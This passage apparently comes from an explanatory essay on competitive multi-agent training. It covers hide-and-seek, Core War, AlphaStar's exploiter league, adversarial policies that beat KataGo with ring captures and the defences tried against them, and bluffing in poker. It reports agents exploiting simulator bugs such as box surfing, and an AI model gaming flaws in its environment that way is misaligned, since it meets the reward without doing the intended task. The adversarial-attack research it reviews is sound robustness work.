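Training relied on help that no animal gets. A second network estimated how much reward each agent could expect, and the training procedure used these estimates to judge whether an action had turned out better or worse than usual. This network received information about everything in the world, including what was hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computing reached only the third of six phases.

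### Six phases

Baker and colleagues counted six phases. In each phase, one team found a strategy that put pressure on the other. The researchers give approximate numbers of games for the second to fifth phases, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the number for the sixth.

| Phase | New strategy | Total games by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
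| 2 | Hiders build a fort from boxes and walls and lock it in place | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes and ramps before the seekers can move | 458 million |

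The amount of training needed varies between runs and settings. Baker and colleagues report elsewhere that their standard model took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth phase. The time each side took to counter the other also varied widely. The hiders countered the ramps within about 10 million games, but the seekers took another 270 million to counter locked ramps.

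The researchers had expected the fourth phase to be the last, because the hiders seemed to have removed the seekers' only tool. In the fifth phase, which the researchers call box surfing, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it across the play area to the fort. This worked because an agent in the simulation moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't touching the ground. Unlike a person in the real world, it doesn't need anything to push against, so if it stands on a box and grabs it, the box moves along with it.

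Baker and colleagues list box surfing among several ways in which agents exploited small flaws in the environment. The sixth phase consists only of a defence against it, so two of the six phases result from a quirk of the programming. Sims saw the same tendency in 1994 and warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that gave them free energy. Competition favours any strategy that works, including exploiting a bug, so the results of a simulated arms race may reflect the simulator as much as the rivalry.

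The phases look like escalation because hiders in the sixth phase still build forts and lock up the ramps, so their strategy should also stop the seekers of the third phase. Rock-paper-scissors players, by contrast, drop one move when they switch to another. But Baker and colleagues identified the phases mainly by measuring how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Those measurements show the order in which behaviour changed, not how the last agents would do against all their predecessors, which Cliff and Miller's test is meant to measure.

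A new strategy did not necessarily bring its team more reward. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. Compared with a single hider, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes during preparation, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Teammates divided the work to some extent, for instance by each bringing a separate box to the fort, but the third hider added rather little.

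### What the arms race depended on

Besides competition, producing all the phases required a large batch size, which is the amount of experience the training procedure gathers before each update to the network. The standard batch contained 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving it made little difference to the number of games needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached the fourth phase within the number of games OpenAI allowed. This is probably because early uses of a ramp succeed only occasionally, so a small batch contains too few successes to stand out from the noise.

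The other requirement was a varied world. When Baker and colleagues made the games more and more alike but kept the batch size the same, fewer phases appeared. The agents and objects still started in random places in all the following versions.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 4 |
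| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | 2 |

In the versions with only two phases, hiders typically ran away and carried boxes as movable shields. With random walls, a single hider and a single seeker went through all six phases, so the arms race didn't need teams. Without walls, there were four phases with teams of different sizes and two without them. Variety in the physical world seems to have mattered at least as much as having more individuals to deal with. This makes hide-and-seek harder to treat as a model of social intelligence and fits better with ecological explanations of brain size.

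Having rivals helped in a way that rewarding curiosity did not. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When "situation" meant only the positions of the boxes, these agents moved the boxes a great deal. When it included everything the agents could observe, there were so many new situations that they rarely interacted with the boxes. In both cases, they built nothing recognisable. A researcher who rewards novelty has to decide which kinds are interesting, whereas in hide-and-seek the opponents' behaviour determined which kinds mattered.

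### What the agents learned

To test whether the agents had gained more general abilities, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks in the same kind of world. They compared agents pretrained on hide-and-seek with agents pretrained to seek novelty and with networks that started from scratch. All the agents trained further on each task, though in the counting task only a small added part of the network learned.

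- In object counting, an agent watched six boxes slide behind a wall to the left or right and had to report how many had gone each way. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers.
- In lock and return, an agent had to find a box, lock it and go back to where it started. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both of the others.
- In sequential lock, an agent had to discover the right order for locking four boxes. The hide-and-seek agents were again slightly better.
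- In construction from a blueprint, an agent had to put boxes on marked spots. The hide-and-seek agents were slightly better here too.
- In shelter construction, an agent had to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents ended up at the same level as networks that started from scratch, but learned a little more slowly.

The most informative of these results is for shelter construction. The agents had built shelters around themselves over hundreds of millions of games, yet they had no head start in building one around something else. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning that the network had learned to build shelters as part of playing hide-and-seek rather than as an ability it could use separately.

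The researchers also tested agents saved from each of the six phases. On lock and return, agents from the sixth phase did 20 percent better than agents from the first, so their memory for places apparently improved during the arms race. Object counting was best in the first phase and then got worse. On the two building tasks, the phase made little difference, and agents that had never used a tool did about as well as box surfers. The computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to enable them to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot, as humans and higher animals can. These results suggest that the agents were mostly fitted to their niche.

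None of the five tasks involved another agent, so they don't show what the agents had learned about their opponents. The strategies that won at hide-and-seek work whatever the seekers know. A locked fort, for example, keeps out a seeker that knows exactly where the hiders are. A child who hides has to guess where the seeker will look, and may leave a shoe sticking out from behind the wrong curtain as a decoy. The six phases include no decoys or bluffs, and no hider that changes its plan because of what a seeker has seen.

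The agents must have learned something about how their opponents move, since the network received the positions and speeds of any agents in view. They may or may not have taken account of what an opponent could see or remember. A test for this, like Emery and Clayton's with scrub-jays, would vary whether the seekers could watch the hiders during the preparation phase.

In one variant of the game, Baker and colleagues rewarded seekers for collecting food and hiders for protecting it. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, and a third followed with a box to wall them in. The hiders coordinated well with each other but treated their rivals like ramps, as objects to move out of the way and shut in, which suggests how far from social the agents' solutions could be.

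Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the original game allows a limited range of strategies and will probably never go beyond six phases. Once the hiders have locked up every movable object, the seekers have nothing left to use. The opponents kept setting each other new problems, but every problem had to be made of boxes, ramps and walls, whereas in Humphrey's ratchet the problem each animal faced was another animal's intelligence.

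### Programs that evolve to crash each other

A later experiment used Core War, a 1984 game that gives competitors far more room for invention. The game takes place in the memory of a simulated computer, usually a ring of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. Players write short programs, called warriors, which take turns executing an instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code and its own. If a warrior executes an invalid instruction planted by its opponent, the part of the warrior that executed it stops running. Human players have written warriors that scatter these instructions through memory, copy themselves to new places, or search for their opponent before attacking. The simulated computer can in principle run any computation, so the rules don't set an obvious limit on strategy.

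Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve warriors against their own predecessors. A run works as follows:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Evolve a second warrior that does well against the first.
3. Evolve a third that does well in a battle with both of them, and go on in the same way, adding one warrior per round.
4. Never change the earlier warriors.

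Random changes to a program usually break it, so the language model supplies the mutations instead. The model receives a short manual for the programming language and an existing warrior, and rewrites the warrior in a way that might improve it. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and found little benefit from larger models in early trials.

Within each round, the procedure sorts warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use. A new warrior competes for a place only with the one already in its square. This keeps unusual designs in the population long enough to lead to better ones. When Kumar and colleagues removed the grid, each round produced clearly weaker warriors.

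A battle with $N$ warriors lasts up to $T$ steps, and the warriors still running at each step share $N/T$ points:

$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau},$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if warrior $i$ is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it isn't. If one of two warriors crashes the other halfway through, each earns 0.5 points in the first half. The survivor then collects the whole of the second half, another 1 point, and wins by 1.5 to 0.5.

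As with Sims's creatures, the two scores add up to 2 however well the warriors play. Kumar and colleagues therefore measured progress against 317 human-written warriors. They define a warrior's generality as the share of these that it beats or ties one-on-one.

### Specialists, generalists and cycles

For comparison, they first evolved warriors against a single fixed opponent, once for each of 294 human warriors. Warriors that the language model wrote without evolution beat 1.7 percent of the human ones on average, though much stronger models exist now, so that figure is a poor guide to what a language model could write today. Of the human warriors, 96.3 percent lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but an average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 percent. Like Rice's male fruit flies, the evolved warriors had improved against a fixed target, and most of what they gained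 was useful only against that target.

The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human warrior. Average generality rose over the rounds. One of the best warriors, which Kumar and colleagues chose as an example, beat 80 percent of the human warriors and tied with about 4 percent. None of the runs trained against the whole human collection, so this is progress against new competitors, the global kind that Simione and Nolfi could not find in experiments up to 2019. This progress is limited, because the human collection is fixed and its programmers had no chance to respond.

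Kumar and colleagues also varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. They counted a cycle whenever warrior A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. When new warriors faced up to ten predecessors, there were 77 percent fewer cycles than when they faced only the latest one. We would expect this from the theory of fictitious play and double oracle.

However, generality rose even in the runs with only one opponent, which suggests that Core War has a substantial transitive part. But these runs had some memory that a pure version of this method would lack. Each round began with all the earlier champions as breeding stock, so good code could survive even when the program containing it was no longer an opponent.

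Kumar and colleagues were most surprised that warriors from separate runs became more alike in behaviour over successive rounds, although their code stayed as varied as before. They described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human warriors. They compare the convergence to the eyes of mammals and insects, which evolved separately to do similar work. The effect is weak. It appears only in averages over many runs, and at the observed rate full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run as the rounds went by, but the method partly guarantees this, because one more opponent matters less when there are already many.

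Despite its name, Digital Red Queen evolves only one side of an arms race. Each new warrior adapts to a growing collection of older ones that stay fixed, so no two lineages evolve in response to each other. Kumar and colleagues suggest next evolving many warriors at once, which would be closer to nature.

The language model didn't acquire an interactive history either. Its weights stayed the same throughout, and its prompts for rewriting a warrior didn't include the results of earlier battles. The surviving programs held whatever information the process gained about rivals.

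## Training in populations and the test of unfamiliar opponents

People respond to their opponents, and so does a program trained to find an opponent's weaknesses, whereas the warriors in the Core War experiment were a fixed collection. An agent trained only against copies of itself may play poorly against people or such a program. Researchers train agents in populations partly to prevent this narrow adaptation, since varied opponents make it harder for a learner to keep cycling through the same strategies.

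### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. A player scores by bringing the other team's flag back to their own flag while their own flag is at its base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and reappears at their own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Every game used a new, randomly generated map, and each agent saw only the pixels a human player would see from the same spot.

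The population had 30 agents that learned at the same time, each with its own network. For each game, the training system drew teammates and opponents from the population, favouring agents of similar skill so that the result was uncertain enough to learn from. An agent therefore had to work with changing teammates, and a teammate in one game could be an opponent in the next.

A single win or loss after thousands of actions gives an agent little to learn from, and agents that received only this signal learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent $p$ an internal reward, $r_t = w_p(\rho_t)$. Here $\rho_t$ stands for the points the game awards for events such as picking up a flag, and $w_p$ for how much the agent values each of 13 such events. Two processes then ran together:

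1. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's policy to collect more internal reward.
2. An evolutionary process replaced agents that won too rarely with mutated copies of better ones, including their internal rewards and settings such as the speed of learning.

The evolutionary process selected only for winning, so an internal reward survived if pursuing it led to wins. Hunger and pain similarly guide what an animal learns during its life because they helped its ancestors reproduce. Early in training, the agents' internal rewards put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both doubled. Midway through training, agents often followed a teammate, but they later mostly stopped and defended their base more.

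Jaderberg and colleagues could work out many facts about the game from the activity inside an agent's network, including whether the agent had recently seen its teammate. One neuron was active only when the teammate held the flag. The agents evidently tracked their teammates' situation, although that doesn't require any idea of what a teammate knows or intends.

The agents then played with and against people who had experience of first-person games, on maps that were new to both. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Humans beat two agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and then with a 5 percent probability. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The evidence is weak, since a strong agent might occasionally win whatever its partner does.

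Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and greater accuracy. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and 80 percent of their tagging attempts hit, compared with 48 percent. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, they won less often, but still more often than humans.

In a separate study, two professional games testers, who could talk freely to each other, played repeatedly against the same pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice they won 25 percent of games and drew 6.3 percent. The agents weren't learning during these games, so the testers could have repeated any trick that worked. But twelve hours is little time to look for weaknesses compared with the 450,000 games the agents had trained on.

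### The AlphaStar league

None of the Capture the Flag agents had the specific task of exposing another's weaknesses. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, trained in a league that included such agents. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and commands an army, usually without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. Players choose one of three factions, called races, that need different strategies. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the training, which went as follows:

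1. For each race, a network learned to predict the actions of human players from a collection of 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22 percent. It then trained further on 16,000 games won by especially strong players.
2. Twelve agents started as copies of these networks and improved by reinforcement learning. They gained 1 point for a win, lost 1 for a defeat, and paid a penalty for departing from what the imitation network would do.
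3. The league regularly saved copies of the agents as new opponents. These copies never changed again. After 44 days it had almost 900 players.

The twelve agents were of three kinds, which differed mainly in whom they played:

| Agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), and old main agents it can no longer beat or saved main exploiters (15%) | Never |
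| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or easier saved versions of them while it is struggling | Whenever the league saves a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | With a 25% chance when the league saves a copy |

A main exploiter trains only to beat the three current main agents. Once it beats all three in more than 70 percent of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy of it and restarts its training. The main agents then have to learn to beat the saved copy. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can counter.

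Giving every saved player an equal chance of being the opponent, as fictitious play does, would waste most games on opponents that the agent already beats. The league instead chooses opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{(1-p_B)^k}{\sum_C (1-p_C)^k},$$

where $p_B$ is the share of games that $A$ wins against $B$, the sum covers all the candidates, and $k$ sets how strongly the league favours hard opponents. Suppose $k = 2$ and there are three opponents, which $A$ beats in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so $A$ plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 percent of its games. A rare strategy that beats $A$ thus gets a lot of attention, whereas with equal chances it would be one opponent among hundreds.

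Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments, with one map, one race and less training, to measure what each part added. They rated the main agents on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" program scores 603. They also measured how hard each league as a whole was to exploit.

| League | Rating of main agents | Score of whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
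| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters improved the rating moderately and the league's resistance to exploitation much more. The choice of opponents also had little effect on the rating but a large effect on how well an agent played against its own past versions. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 from mixing self-play with saved opponents. But its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixture. The self-play agent had forgotten much more than the small difference in ratings suggests.

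Human game records made the largest difference. Without them, the agent's rating was 149, below the 418 of the game's "Very Easy" program. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning that used imitation only as a starting point reached 1,020. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised the rating to 1,400, and rewarding the agent for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540.

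Vinyals and colleagues explain why competition alone wasn't enough. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It would have to take thousands of correct steps by chance before aircraft gave it an advantage. Human players had already found such strategies by competing with each other, and AlphaStar learned some of them from recordings of their games.

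AlphaStar's final agents placed above 99.8 percent of ranked human players on StarCraft II's official server. They played under anonymous accounts, so their opponents couldn't study them, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't directly measure how AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly. The main exploiters became less successful as training continued, which suggests that the main agents had fewer obvious weaknesses. However, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained to pursue particular goals are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's were, so AlphaStar's exploiters probably missed some.

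### A superhuman Go program and a weak opponent

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play without such a league. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these suggestions to look ahead. KataGo plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a copy of KataGo that no longer learned. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Because the program began with random play and would have lost every game against the full KataGo, it first faced early versions, then later ones, and finally versions that searched further ahead.

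The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after only 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's own training. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They therefore trained another, using about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's training. It won the following shares of games against KataGo without the change to passing:

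| Steps of search by KataGo per move | Games | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 steps per move. At 10 million steps, it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is usually 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

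Human amateurs beat this attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, which forms a cycle. Wang and colleagues point out that this conflicts with Czarnecki and colleagues' argument that cycles become rarer among strong players. One could reply that KataGo is still far from perfect play, since a perfect player would not have this weakness. If so, a program's strength against humans is poor evidence of how close it is to perfect play.

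A person could use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. By contrast, when Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in an official match in 2026, Shin received a two-stone head start and extra time to make the contest roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

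Other players have since used rings to beat several other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. Wang and colleagues' attacker also won games against two programs it had never played, but only 6.1 percent against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Many programs therefore share the weakness, although beating each one takes a somewhat different attack.

### Defences and new attacks

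In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start 0.08 percent of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 steps per move. But after more training against the defended version, the attacker won 47 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence along with two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. New attackers beat all three defences:

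| Defence | Attack | Steps of search by defender | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
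| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attacker with a 65 percent win rate against the December 2023 version won only 27 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing.

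In the nine-round arms race experiment, researchers could test every attacker against every defender. With a little search, defenders generally beat all earlier attackers, and attackers beat earlier defenders. That would look like steady escalation on a Cliff and Miller grid. But a separate attacker that had never met the intermediate defenders beat the final defender in 81 percent of games after less than 5 percent as much training. This is close to what Simione and Nolfi call historical progress without global progress, though the defender did gain some general protection. When the defender searched 4,096 steps, the same attacker won only 4 percent of games.

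To a human player, the rings in the nine rounds differed only slightly and were about equally easy to deal with. The defenders seem to have learned to handle particular versions of the ring, but not rings in general. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many versions a defender could face.

In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They played 720 games against Wang and colleagues' attacker, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The attacker succeeded in 24 percent of games against the mixed network and 70 percent against a purely convolutional one. This is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against their network, and new attackers had defeated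 the earlier defences.

### Why equilibrium theory did not prevent the failure

Unlike Diplomacy, Go is a two-player zero-sum game. In such games, idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium strategy, which would do at least as well against an opponent that plays strangely as against one that plays perfectly.

The idealised forms assume that a learner can find a best response in the whole game. KataGo's training improves its network only on the positions that come up, which are a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{172}$ possible in Go. A safe strategy needs a good reply in every position that an opponent could bring about. Self-play gives little practice in positions that only a poor player would normally aim for.

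Suppose that dangerous rings arise in one self-play game in a million, and that the network always loses when they do. Correcting the mistake would improve its self-play results by at most one game in a million, but an opponent who can produce a ring in every game would win every time. Exploitability depends on how the network does against this worst-case opponent, while training mostly reduces the mistakes that make it lose games against itself.

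A copy of the program also shares its mistakes. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, and training may never correct the error. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that playing one opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration. Their transformer experiment makes it unlikely that convolution alone is the cause, but they don't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

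The experiment by Ju and colleagues also suggests that self-play is not the only cause. Both of their networks for full-sized Go learned from a million games between strong human players, yet the convolutional one still lost to the ring attack in most games. Such rings are probably rare in both human games and self-play. People can nevertheless learn to defend against the attack from a simple explanation.

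In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues argue that two-player zero-sum games eventually stop giving agents new experience, because only a few strategies remain competitive as skill increases. The ring attack suggests that training can stop producing new experience long before an agent has exhausted the game, since Go still contained strategies that KataGo couldn't handle but rarely encountered in games against itself.

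Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training in populations might help. AlphaStar's main exploiters do much the same job as the attackers in Go. The nine rounds of attack and defence resemble a small league with one exploiter, which is some evidence that adding an exploiter isn't enough. But each attacker in that experiment was trained starting from the previous one, and all of them used rings. AlphaStar restarted its main exploiters, which gave them a better chance of finding something different.

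### The comparison with island animals

Like KataGo, animals on remote islands can do well in familiar conditions and still be vulnerable to an unfamiliar opponent. The forest birds of Guam were well adapted to the conditions they had met, but they had evolved without tree-climbing snakes, and most of the native species disappeared from the island after the brown tree snake arrived in the mid-twentieth century. The snake did not need to be better than the birds at finding fruit or insects, just as KataGo's attacker did not need to be good at Go in general.

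The comparison fails in several ways. Island animals often have few enemies, whereas KataGo had played millions of games against a strong opponent and lacked practice only against one kind of attack. Island species may also lose defences their ancestors had, because fleeing or keeping watch takes time and energy they could use for feeding. KataGo had no earlier defence to lose, and Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no fundamental conflict between playing well in normal games and resisting attacks.

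The snake also evolved elsewhere, while the attacker trained specifically against KataGo and could consult its network. That made the attacker more like Rice's male fruit flies, which adapted to females that could not evolve in response. KataGo's weights stay the same from game to game, so a player who finds a winning trick can reuse it until somebody retrains the program, whereas a bird that escapes a snake may be more careful next time.

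## Bluffing in poker and Stratego

Unlike Go players, poker players hide their cards and Stratego players hide the ranks of their pieces. A player whose actions always match what they hold soon reveals it. Programs trained by self-play learned to bluff in both games, although they were rewarded only for winning and nobody told them to mislead opponents. A game small enough to solve by hand shows why.

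### A small bluffing game

Two players have put 100 chips into a pot. The bettor draws a card that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and the caller can't see it. The bettor may bet 50 chips or check, which means adding nothing. After a check, the bettor shows the card and the winner takes the pot. After a bet, the caller may fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 50 chips too, and then the bettor shows the card and the winner takes everything.

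The bettor should always bet with a winning card, since this earns the 100 chips in the pot, plus 50 more if the other player calls. Suppose the bettor also bluffs with a fraction $b$ of losing cards. Calling a bluff gains 150 chips, and calling a winning card loses 50. If a share $q$ of all bets are bluffs, calling earns $150q - 50(1-q)$ on average, while folding earns nothing. The caller is indifferent when these are equal, at $q = 1/4$. Because winning and losing cards are equally common, $q = b/(1+b)$, which gives $b = 1/3$, so the bettor should bluff with one losing card in three.

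We can find the caller's strategy in the same way. If the caller calls a fraction $c$ of bets, a bluff earns $100(1-c) - 50c$ and a check with a losing card earns nothing. These are equal at $c = 2/3$. Over both kinds of card, the bettor's average winnings are

$$V = \tfrac12(100+50c) + \tfrac12 b\,(100-150c) = 50 + 25c + 50b - 75bc.$$

| Bettor's habit with losing cards | Caller's best reply | Bettor's average winnings |
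|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | Always fold | 50 |
| Bluffs one time in three | Makes no difference | 66.7 |
| Always bluffs | Always call | 50 |

Against an opponent who calls two bets in three, the bluffs themselves earn nothing on average. They help indirectly, because an opponent who knows that some bets are bluffs has to call sometimes, and then loses extra chips to winning cards. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), a member of the team behind the Stratego program Ataraxos says that frequent bluffing teaches the opponent to expect it, which makes each bluff worth less. McNally and Jackson's deceivers faced the same limit when cooperators became better at spotting them.

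### Learning from regret

A program can learn these frequencies by playing against itself and keeping track of regret. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by always taking it than by playing as they did. If $v_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $\pi_t(a)$ is the probability with which the player chose it, the total regret after $T$ rounds is

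$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[v_t(a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_t(a')\,v_t(a')\Big].$$

In regret matching, the player then chooses only among actions with positive total regret, each with probability proportional to that regret. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses at random.

Suppose both players in the bluffing game start at random, so the bettor bluffs half the time with a losing card and the caller calls half the time. On average, a bluff earns $\tfrac12 \times 100 - \tfrac12 \times 50 = 25$ chips, a check earns 0, and the bettor's mixture of the two earns 12.5. The regret is $25 - 12.5 = 12.5$ for bluffing and $0 - 12.5 = -12.5$ for checking. Only bluffing has positive regret, so in the next round the bettor bluffs every time with a losing card.

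The caller is also learning. Half of the bets in the first round were bluffs, so calling earned more than folding, and the caller now calls every time. The bettor's bluffs lose 50 chips each, and regret for checking builds up:

| Round | Chance of bluffing | Chance of a call | A bluff earns | The mixture earns | Total regret for bluffing | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
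| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −50 | −50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | −50 | −12.5 | −25 | 50 |

In the fourth round the bettor doesn't bluff at all. The strategies keep swinging like this, but as Nebel and Mattmüller note in *Game Theory*, when both players of a zero-sum game use regret matching, their average strategies over all rounds converge to equilibrium. In this game, the averages approach bluffing with one in three losing cards and calling two in three bets. They converge because regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If neither player's average regret exceeds 1 chip, neither could gain more than 2 chips per round by switching from their average strategy while the other player keeps theirs.

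Poker hands involve many decisions in a row, and a complete plan for all of them is far too large to treat as a single action. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which applies regret matching separately at each decision point. A decision point covers every situation that looks the same to the player, whatever the opponent holds. The version that most strong poker programs use works roughly as follows:

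1. Choose one player as the learner and simulate a hand, with everyone using their current strategy.
2. At each of the learner's decisions, work out what every alternative would have earned, including the decisions that would have followed it.
3. Add the differences to the regrets stored for that decision point.
4. Update the learner's strategy by regret matching, then start another hand with a different learner.

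The basic form of CFR also weights each regret by the probability that chance and the other players would bring about that decision if the learner tried to reach it. In the first round of our example, calling a bet earned 50 chips on average and the caller's mixture earned 25, so the regret for calling was 25. But the bettor, playing at random, bet only half the time, so the caller adds just 12.5. The table above omits the bettor's weight for a losing card, but that weight is always 1/2, so including it would change none of the probabilities.

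The program can do this because it knows both sides' strategies and can replay a hand with a different choice. No animal gets such detailed feedback. A young monkey that screams to get food never finds out what would have happened if it had kept quiet.

### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017 a poker program called Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game in which each player has two private cards and may bet any amount up to all their remaining chips. Over 120,000 hands, it won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the forced bet that sets the stakes) and finished ahead of each professional individually.

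Two-player no-limit hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many for a program to store regrets for each one. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus first learned to play a simplified version, in which it considered only some bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. In the last of the four betting rounds, for example, it sorted 2.4 billion possible situations into 1.25 million groups. Self-play with a form of CFR produced a stored strategy, the blueprint, for this version. Libratus usually followed the blueprint in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it searched for a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand.

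Search is harder in poker than in chess because the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. Suppose you must secretly commit to rock, paper or scissors before your opponent chooses. If you look one move ahead and assume the opponent will play each move a third of the time, all three options look equally good. You might then choose rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would switch to paper.

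Libratus guarded against this by letting the opponent in its calculations choose, with any hand, between playing on against the new strategy and taking the amount that hand was worth under the blueprint. A new strategy that left the opponent better off with some hand would therefore show up as a loss.

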